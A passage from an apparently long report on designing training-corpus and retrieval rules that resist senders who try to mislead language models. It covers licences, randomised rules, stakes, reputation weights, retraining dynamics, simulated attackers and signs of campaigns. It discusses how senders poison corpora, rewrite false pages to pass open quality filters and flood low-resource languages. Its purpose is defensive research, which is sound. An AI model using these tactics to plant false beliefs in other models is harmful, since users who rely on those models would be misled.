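Many publishers now keep their text from AI companies. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web corpus, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, over a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers. Senders who want to influence readers often give their text away, so a developer who pays nothing gets too much of it. A licence can bring back publishers who write to earn money instead.

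If the developer paid 1 for every page and a language model could write one for 0.10, people with nothing to report would supply thousands of pages. Paying for a newsroom's whole output avoids this. A licence also identifies the publisher and gives it an income to lose. A publisher that expects 200 in future fees has as much at stake as the site in the audit example, and it can't avoid losing them by changing its web address.

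Small publishers may be unable to negotiate such contracts, so licences could further increase large publishers' share of the corpus. Paying for text could do more good in languages that have little of it. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, and in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues warn that a sender may find it easier to saturate the web in such a language. A developer could reduce this risk by commissioning new text. The argument for licences rests on incentives, and nobody seems to have measured whether licensed text makes a model harder to mislead.

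### Should the developer publish its rule?

Knowing a rule makes it easier for senders to game, but the rule can't deter them unless they know about it. Announcing that the choice between rules will be random avoids part of this dilemma.

Suppose one rule is to endorse any supplement with a registered trial, and another is to endorse any supplement that independent newspapers have covered favourably. An endorsement is worth 100 to the manufacturer, and faking either kind of evidence costs 60. Under either rule alone, a manufacturer with a useless product fakes the evidence and gains 40. If the developer instead announces that it will toss a coin for every question to decide which rule applies, faking one kind of evidence costs 60 and brings in 50 on average, while faking both costs 120 and brings in 100. Both options lose money, so the manufacturer fakes neither.

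The coin helps only if faking one kind of evidence costs between 50 and 100. Below 50, the manufacturer gains by faking both. Above 100, either rule alone is enough to deter faking.

With the coin, an honest seller with a trial but no press coverage gets only half the endorsements it deserves. A fixed rule that required both kinds of evidence would be worse for this seller, which would have to fake the coverage, at a cost of 60, to gain 100. With the coin, faking coverage would gain it only another 50, less than the cost, so it stays honest.

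*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best random mix of rules is never worse than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a mix with one member. Geary and Gouk tested mixes of two rules on data about loans, card fraud and house prices, with simulated applicants who gamed the rules. At the difficulty of gaming that most favoured mixing, the mixes were 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best fixed rule. Adding a third rule brought little further benefit.

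They also tested a fixed rule that the decision-maker kept secret. At first it did at least as well as the mix, but it lost its advantage once applicants had pooled about 100 decisions. A campaign that can run dozens of trials a day could gather that many in a few days. Senders can't learn to predict a random choice, provided the developer really makes it at random. Geary and Gouk note that this may require audited randomness.

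Hiding a rule can also make the decision-maker's task harder. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. They still game the rule, but the decision-maker can no longer predict how. If each earlier rule gets 0.9 times the weight of the one after it, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of about ten. Writers who guess at a corpus policy from the behaviour of past models are in much the same position as the people in this model.

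A third option is to announce a list of possible rules without giving any odds. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes that people are cautious and change their behaviour only if this gets them accepted under every rule on the list. On artificial data, a single published rule was right 88.4% of the time, a list of two 94.5%, and a list of three 99.2%. Longer lists aren't always better, because they can require more effort from deserving people who want to be sure of acceptance. In another test on artificial data, that effort first fell as the list grew and then rose moderately.

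People writing for the web may not be cautious when they don't know which rule is in use. A marketing firm with a thousand pages can try something and see whether it works, whereas an applicant with one chance at a job may prepare for every possible interview. Geary and Gouk found that ambiguity, too, lost its advantage once people could tell the possible rules apart, although this sometimes took deliberate probing.

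A developer should therefore publish the standards that make lying harder or riskier, such as how many independent sources a claim needs and the penalty for faking one. It has less reason to release the exact classifier used in a quality filter, since a sender can use it to revise false pages until they pass. Graf and colleagues observe that open pipelines let attackers do this, though nobody has yet measured how much it helps them.

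### Making senders stake something

An audit penalises a liar only after the developer has caught it. A stake is money that the sender puts up before anyone tests its claim, so a liar can't escape the penalty by using a throwaway domain.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts from drug approval, where the cost of the trial is the stake. The reliability of the same statistical test depends on how much approval is worth to the company. In one example, a company pays $10 million for a trial that 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones pass. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million, so it does. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would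 then be ineffective.

Bluffing never pays if

chance that a false claim passes × value of passing ≤ stake

Suppose a shopping assistant's endorsement is worth 100 to a supplement manufacturer. If a disinterested laboratory runs the test, 10% of useless supplements pass, so a stake of 10 is enough. If the manufacturer uses the test it prefers, it has to stake 43, because that test is easier and 43% of useless supplements pass.

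The developer doesn't need to know how many supplements work, which is a great advantage on subjects where most of the records come from manufacturers. The reward can also vary with the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues show that a manufacturer can't expect to gain by bluffing as long as the average reward for a false claim is no more than the stake. A reward equal to the stake multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result meets this condition. With the laboratory's test and a stake of 10, a favourable result earns 90 and an unfavourable one about 1.1. A useless supplement then earns 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 1.1, or 10 on average, so its manufacturer just breaks even. A developer could apply this by giving stronger evidence a more prominent place in the answer.

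Stakes can also keep honest senders away. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts it as an error when an effective product never enters the process because its expected revenue is too low. A stricter standard keeps out weak products but also some good ones, such as drugs for rare diseases. A sender whose treatment passes the laboratory's test 90% of the time won't pay a stake of 10 if an endorsement is worth only 8 to them. The stake should be proportional to the endorsement's value to the sender, though the sender has a reason to understate that value.

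Letting senders choose their stakes can make them reveal how confident they are. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies menus in which each option combines a test, a reward and a price. Suppose 90% of working supplements and 10% of useless ones pass a lenient test, while 60% of working supplements and 1% of useless ones pass a strict test. Passing either test is worth 100 to the manufacturer. The table shows each manufacturer's expected profit.

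| Manufacturer's belief that its supplement works | Lenient test, stake of 30 | Strict test, stake of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 | 38 |
| 30% | 4 | 9 |
| 0% | −20 | −9 |

A manufacturer that is confident in its product chooses the lenient test, one that has doubts chooses the strict test, and one that knows its product is useless chooses neither. Shi and colleagues prove that a well-designed menu of tests can match the accuracy of a decision-maker who knew every sender's private belief, and that it can cost almost nothing extra.

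All of these results assume that senders can't fake the outcome of the test. They apply to a company that asks a shopping assistant to list its product and has it tested by an outside laboratory, but not to the anonymous author of a web page, who has no contract with the developer. The developer shouldn't keep the stakes, because it would then profit whenever it rejected a claim.

### Do reputation weights entrench official views?

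Weighting sites by their past accuracy requires someone to decide which claims were accurate, and the easiest way is to compare them with official sources. A site that correctly contradicted a health ministry would then be given less weight, and later models would repeat the ministry's mistake with more confidence. Models already tend to favour government agencies over individuals, and these weights would strengthen that tendency. New sites also start with no record, and if models give them no weight, they may never build one.

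Treating all pages alike, though, gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most, and governments can afford to publish a great deal. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, where nobody had weighted the sources, documents that matched state articles far outnumbered those from Wikipedia.

The developer can also score sources only on claims that events later settled, such as the result of an election or a trial. A source that contradicted the ministry and turned out to be right would then gain weight. New sources can earn a high score quickly. Suppose every source starts as if it had been right on 7 of its last 10 claims. A new site that gets its next 20 claims right then scores 27 out of 30, or 90%, about the same as an old newspaper that was right on 900 of 1,000 claims. To keep throwaway sites from exploiting the generous starting score, the developer can check newcomers' pages early and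 give them little weight until it has checked them.

These replies don't answer the objection for claims that no later event confirms or refutes. A state outlet can be right about a thousand summit dates and still lie about secret prisons, and no election or trial will expose the lie and correct the outlet's score. For such claims, the developer should keep the dissenting sources in the corpus with their labels, so that the model can report who says what.

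The table compares the rules by their likely effect on five kinds of sender. Its entries are judgements based on the theory and partial evidence above, because nobody seems to have tested the rules side by side.

| Rule | Seller under its own name | State outlet | Disguised network | Saboteurs | Honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Little effect | Removes exact reprints | Fails against rewriting | Fails against generated text | May lose its page to a larger copier |
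| Quality filter | Fails against restyling | Little effect | Fails against restyling | Stops only crude text | Harmed if its style or subject scores low |
| Reputation weights | Work on claims that get settled | Work if set by subject | Work unless it buys a record | Work, except in comments on trusted sites | Starts with little weight |
| Source labels | Help the model discount praise | Help if the state link is named | Mislead unless the owner is known | Help if comments have their own label | No penalty |
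| Audits with exclusion | Strong deterrent | Work only on checkable facts | Fail without a waiting period | Fail without a waiting period | Must wait, and may suffer from mistakes |
| Cut-off date | Keeps old advertising | Keeps old propaganda | Removes most of it | Removes most of it | Shut out |
| Licences | Little effect | Dilute its share of the corpus | Exclude it if owners must identify themselves | Exclude them | Hard to obtain |
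| Random mix of rules | Deters when faking costs a middling amount | Little effect | Deters when faking costs a middling amount | Little effect | Accepted part of the time |
| Stakes | Deter bluffing if results are genuine | Rarely apply | Deter it | Deter them | A barrier unless in proportion to the claim's value |

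## Checking that a rule survives the writers' response

A developer who compares the nine rules on old web pages will favour those that rely on signals writers had no reason to fake at the time.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this effect in a simulation where a rule scores people on three kinds of behaviour, and those who want a high score change their behaviour once the rule is in force. They compared the standard rule, which best fits the original data, with retrained versions and with their own rule, which allows in advance for how people will respond.

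| Rule | Error on the original data | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Standard, retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Standard, retrained three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Standard, retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Designed for the response | 9.2 | 1.9 |

The standard rule relies almost entirely on the behaviour that best predicts the outcome, which is also the easiest to fake. The rule designed to account for people's response gives that behaviour about a sixth of the weight. Its error on the original data is 34 times the standard rule's, but once people respond it has the lowest error of all. Retraining eventually does almost as well, but the first retrained rule is still very bad, and a developer who trains a new model every few months can't wait for a hundred rounds.

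Björkegren and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. A phone app paid participants if it guessed from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income. To find out how hard each behaviour was to fake, the researchers first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, and found that texts were much easier to fake than calls. On data from before any payments, the standard rule had an error of $3.70, against $3.75 for the one designed to account for faking. When participants could see the rule, the errors were $4.93 for the standard rule and $4.31 for the other. The researchers' model had predicted $4.34 and $3.85, so it ranked the rules correctly but underestimated both errors.

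### Where repeated retraining leads

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In the notation used earlier, A(P, T) is the accuracy that results from applying policy P to texts T, and T(P) is what writers produce in response to P. A policy is *stable* if no other policy would do better on the texts it provokes:

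A(P, T(P)) ≥ A(P′, T(P)) for every other policy P′

It is the *best* policy if no other would do better after writers had responded to that other policy:

A(P, T(P)) ≥ A(P′, T(P′)) for every other policy P′

A developer who keeps retraining on the newest texts can settle only on a stable policy. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Checking that a policy is stable requires only the texts that policy provokes, while showing that it is the best one requires knowing how writers would respond to every other policy.

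In the earlier example of a signal that writers can game, which used Frankel and Kartik's model, the best weight to put on the signal in the current texts is 1/(1 + w²) when writers are responding to a weight of w. Suppose the developer starts by taking the signal at face value and then retrains repeatedly.

| Retraining | Weight | Loss on current texts | Loss after writers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
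| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Eventually | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Whenever the developer raises the weight, writers game more, and the loss is higher than it was in the test on current texts. The two losses are equal only at a weight of 0.68, where retraining no longer changes the weight. The best weight is 0.59. The third retraining comes close to it by accident, but the fourth moves away because 0.73 does better on the texts available then.

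Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the model, and γ how sharply the loss curves upwards. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most this ratio. In a simulation based on data about 18,357 loan applicants, retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little about themselves, but did not settle when they could change a lot. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and best models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model.

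The theorem requires a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which large language models don't have, so it guarantees nothing for them. Its main lesson, that strong responses make retraining unstable, probably still applies.

In the weight example, each retraining near the stable weight of 0.68 overshoots it, leaving a gap about 64% as large as before. If writers' incentives to game vary three times as much, the stable weight is 0.40, but the gap grows with retraining and the weight ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13 forever. The average loss over this cycle is 3.0, compared with 1 for ignoring the signal. A developer can avoid the cycle by moving only halfway to the newly fitted weight each time. Starting from 1, the weight then goes to 0.55, 0.41 and 0.40.

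Smaller steps won't always work. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a precisely stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for that problem. The result is worst-case, but it holds even when the loss is squared error and the data respond linearly to the model.

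*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable policy can even be the worst one available. Suppose that giving a weight w between 0 and 1 to sources of quality q is worth wq − w²/2 to the developer, so the best weight equals the quality. Suppose also that the sources work harder when models use them more, with q = 0.75w. If the developer starts with a weight of 1, it finds a quality of 0.75 and lowers the weight to match. Quality then falls to 0.56, the developer lowers the weight again, and both decline towards zero. But once the sources have responded, a weight of w is worth 0.25w² to the developer, which is highest at 1 and lowest at 0. The outcome resembles the babbling equilibrium of cheap talk.

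Sometimes no single policy is stable. To adapt an example from Perdomo and colleagues, suppose sellers fake all their reviews if the model gives reviews a weight of 0.5 or more, and none otherwise. A weight of 1 makes every review fake, so the developer retrains to 0. Every review is then genuine, so the developer retrains to 1 and the cycle repeats, with each new weight as wrong as possible for the reviews it produces.

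A developer who fits each new weight to all the reviews collected so far does better. The weights are then 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4 and so on, approaching 0.5, which is also the best weight. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a learning method's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, then choosing at random among the models it has produced is nearly stable, however the data change in response to the models. This suggests that a developer should keep texts from earlier rounds when retraining, although a stable mixture of models may still be far from the best policy.

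### Publishers who compete for citations

In AI search, publishers respond to each other as well as to the developer. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, by Sagie Dekel and colleagues at the Technion in Israel, models this competition. It represents each page and the user's question as points in a space where similar content is close together. The system averages the pages closest to the question, and may mix in its own knowledge, to produce an answer in the same space. It then cites publishers according to how close their pages are to the answer. Publishers want citations, but they also want to keep their pages close to what they originally wanted to say.

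If the system cites only the page closest to its answer, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose four publishers originally want to say 0 and a fifth wants to say 1. The answer is the average of the five pages, and tied pages share the citation equally. If everyone publishes their original page, the answer is 0.2 and the four publishers at 0 share the citation. Any one of them can then get the whole citation by moving slightly towards the answer.

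If all five pages are the same, each publisher gets a fifth of the citation, but at least one publisher has moved its page by 0.5 or more. If moving reduces a publisher's payoff by 0.9 times the squared distance, that publisher loses at least 0.225 to get a share worth 0.2, so it would rather move back. Dekel and colleagues prove that no other arrangement is an equilibrium either.

A linear rule can guarantee that publishers eventually stop changing their pages, provided the answer draws on every publisher's page. Under this rule, a page's chance of being cited falls in proportion to how much further it is from the answer than the other pages are. Whenever a publisher gains by changing its page, a single quantity that depends on all the pages rises by the amount of that gain, and it can't rise forever. The guarantee fails if the system uses only some of the pages, as a web search must. In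 one example with three publishers and answers based on two pages, publishers can repeat the same eight changes forever, each of which benefits the publisher making it.

Dekel and colleagues also ran 500 simulations for each setting, typically with five publishers. Winner-takes-all citation almost never settled within 1,000 rounds. When the answer used every page, the linear rule always settled, and so did a rule under which the chance of citation falls smoothly with distance. Both settled less often when the answer used fewer pages.

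The stable systems didn't generally give better answers. In most of the settings where the system mixed in its own knowledge, winner-takes-all produced more relevant answers and citations, but publishers were worse off because they had to change their pages so much. Using more pages made the competition more stable, but using more than two made the answers less relevant, because pages further from the question influenced the answers.

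The retrieval model measures relevance, not truth. A false page counts as perfectly relevant if it matches the answer, and the page itself may have made the answer less accurate. A developer can use the model to study whether competition will become stable, but not whether users will get accurate answers.

### A test with simulated writers

Testing for truth requires claims whose truth the developer already knows. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a developer who can simulate the writers' response well enough can run as many rounds as it likes before deployment. Language models make this practical for text. In the simulator *CSP* (2025), they play authors competing for a high search ranking over repeated rounds. *RLRF* (2025) trains such simulated authors on feedback from the ranking system, and they competed better than ones that had only seen a few examples.

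A developer could adapt these tools to test a corpus policy as follows:

1. Invent several hundred claims, some true and some false, about products and people that don't exist, so that the model can't already know the answers.
2. List the types of sender the rule will face. Give each one a goal, a budget and some private facts, and include honest sellers and newcomers.
3. Have language models write the senders' pages. Apply the rule, then train a small model on the result or let a search system retrieve from it, and record how often the answers are right.
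4. Show each sender what the model concluded, and let it revise its pages within its budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no sender can find a profitable change or the pages go round in a cycle. In a cycle, record both the average accuracy and the lowest.
6. Start again from different pages, since senders may settle in more than one way, and use the lowest score.

If the developer plans to keep the rule fixed, only the senders should change between rounds. If it expects to adjust the rule after launch, it should adjust it in the simulation too. To find the best rule, the developer has to run the whole test on several fixed rules and compare their final scores, because neither version of the simulation finds it by itself. In the original weight example, fixed weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give losses of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.33, so the developer would choose 0.6. That is close to the best weight,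 while retraining would have led to 0.68.

A rule will look safer than it is if the simulated senders are less inventive than real ones. Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find the most effective ways to fake each behaviour, then told participants about those methods. A developer could pay search marketers to attack the rule and record what each success costs. Even rough cost estimates are useful. When Björkegren and colleagues designed a rule assuming that faking was twice as expensive as it really was, its error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 with the correct cost and 3,961 for the standard rule.

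Testing on a small model could also make source labels look useless even if they would help a larger one. In the experiment with invented names, models began to learn noticeably more from reliable sources only at about a billion parameters.

### Signs of failure after adoption

Real writers will do things that no simulation included, so the developer has to keep checking after the rule takes effect, and should take the same measurements beforehand for comparison. With retrieval, it can also apply the rule to a random half of subjects at first. A change that appears equally in both halves probably has a cause other than the rule.

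If answers to the same question begin to differ more between languages, senders may have found a language in which the rule works badly, perhaps because few independent sites publish in it. The developer can check for this by regularly repeating Waight and colleagues' blind comparison of translated answers. A gap can have other causes, such as weaker training in one language or, as in the Latvian study, the way assistants retrieve pages. These causes usually change slowly, so a sudden widening is more informative than the size of the gap. The developer should also include questions nobody has a stake in, such as the melting point of a metal, to see whether the model has simply become worse in one language.

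The model's belief in a claim may also rise with the number of pages alone, which would let senders strengthen that belief by publishing copies. In retrieval, the developer can add paraphrases of one page to the prompt and see whether the model becomes more confident. To test what a model learned in training, the developer can track its confidence in claims that have gained many pages but no new independent source. A rise in confidence may still be justified, because a genuine discovery also produces many pages, and one of them may contain evidence that the developer missed. Repetition can also help a model remember a claim without making it more confident that the claim is true, so the developer should ask the model both what sources report and whether the claim is true. If only the first answer changes, the model has probably learned only that people make the claim.

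A third sign is a sudden increase in similar new sites on one subject. Each week, the developer can count the new domains that share an owner, a page template or a registration date, and compare the counts with those for subjects the rule doesn't affect. This would probably have detected the network around the Kalamazoo Beacon.

But many similar sites can appear at once for innocent reasons, such as an election or a product launch. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes how less successful publishers imitate those at the top of the rankings, which researchers have observed in both people and AI agents. It also cites evidence that language models used for ranking favour text written by language models. This gives honest publishers a reason to use the same tools, which can make their sites similar in style. A shared layout is therefore weak evidence of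 a campaign, and the developer should check whether the new sites repeat the same claims without adding any facts of their own.

The developer can combine these signs using the odds calculation. Suppose 5% of subjects have a campaign, and a burst of similar sites appears on 90% of those and 20% of the others. A burst then raises the probability of a campaign to only 19%. Suppose belief also rises without new independent evidence, which happens on 60% of subjects with a campaign and 10% of those without, whether or not there is a burst. The two signs together raise the probability to 59%, which is enough to have someone investigate the sites but not to exclude them automatically.
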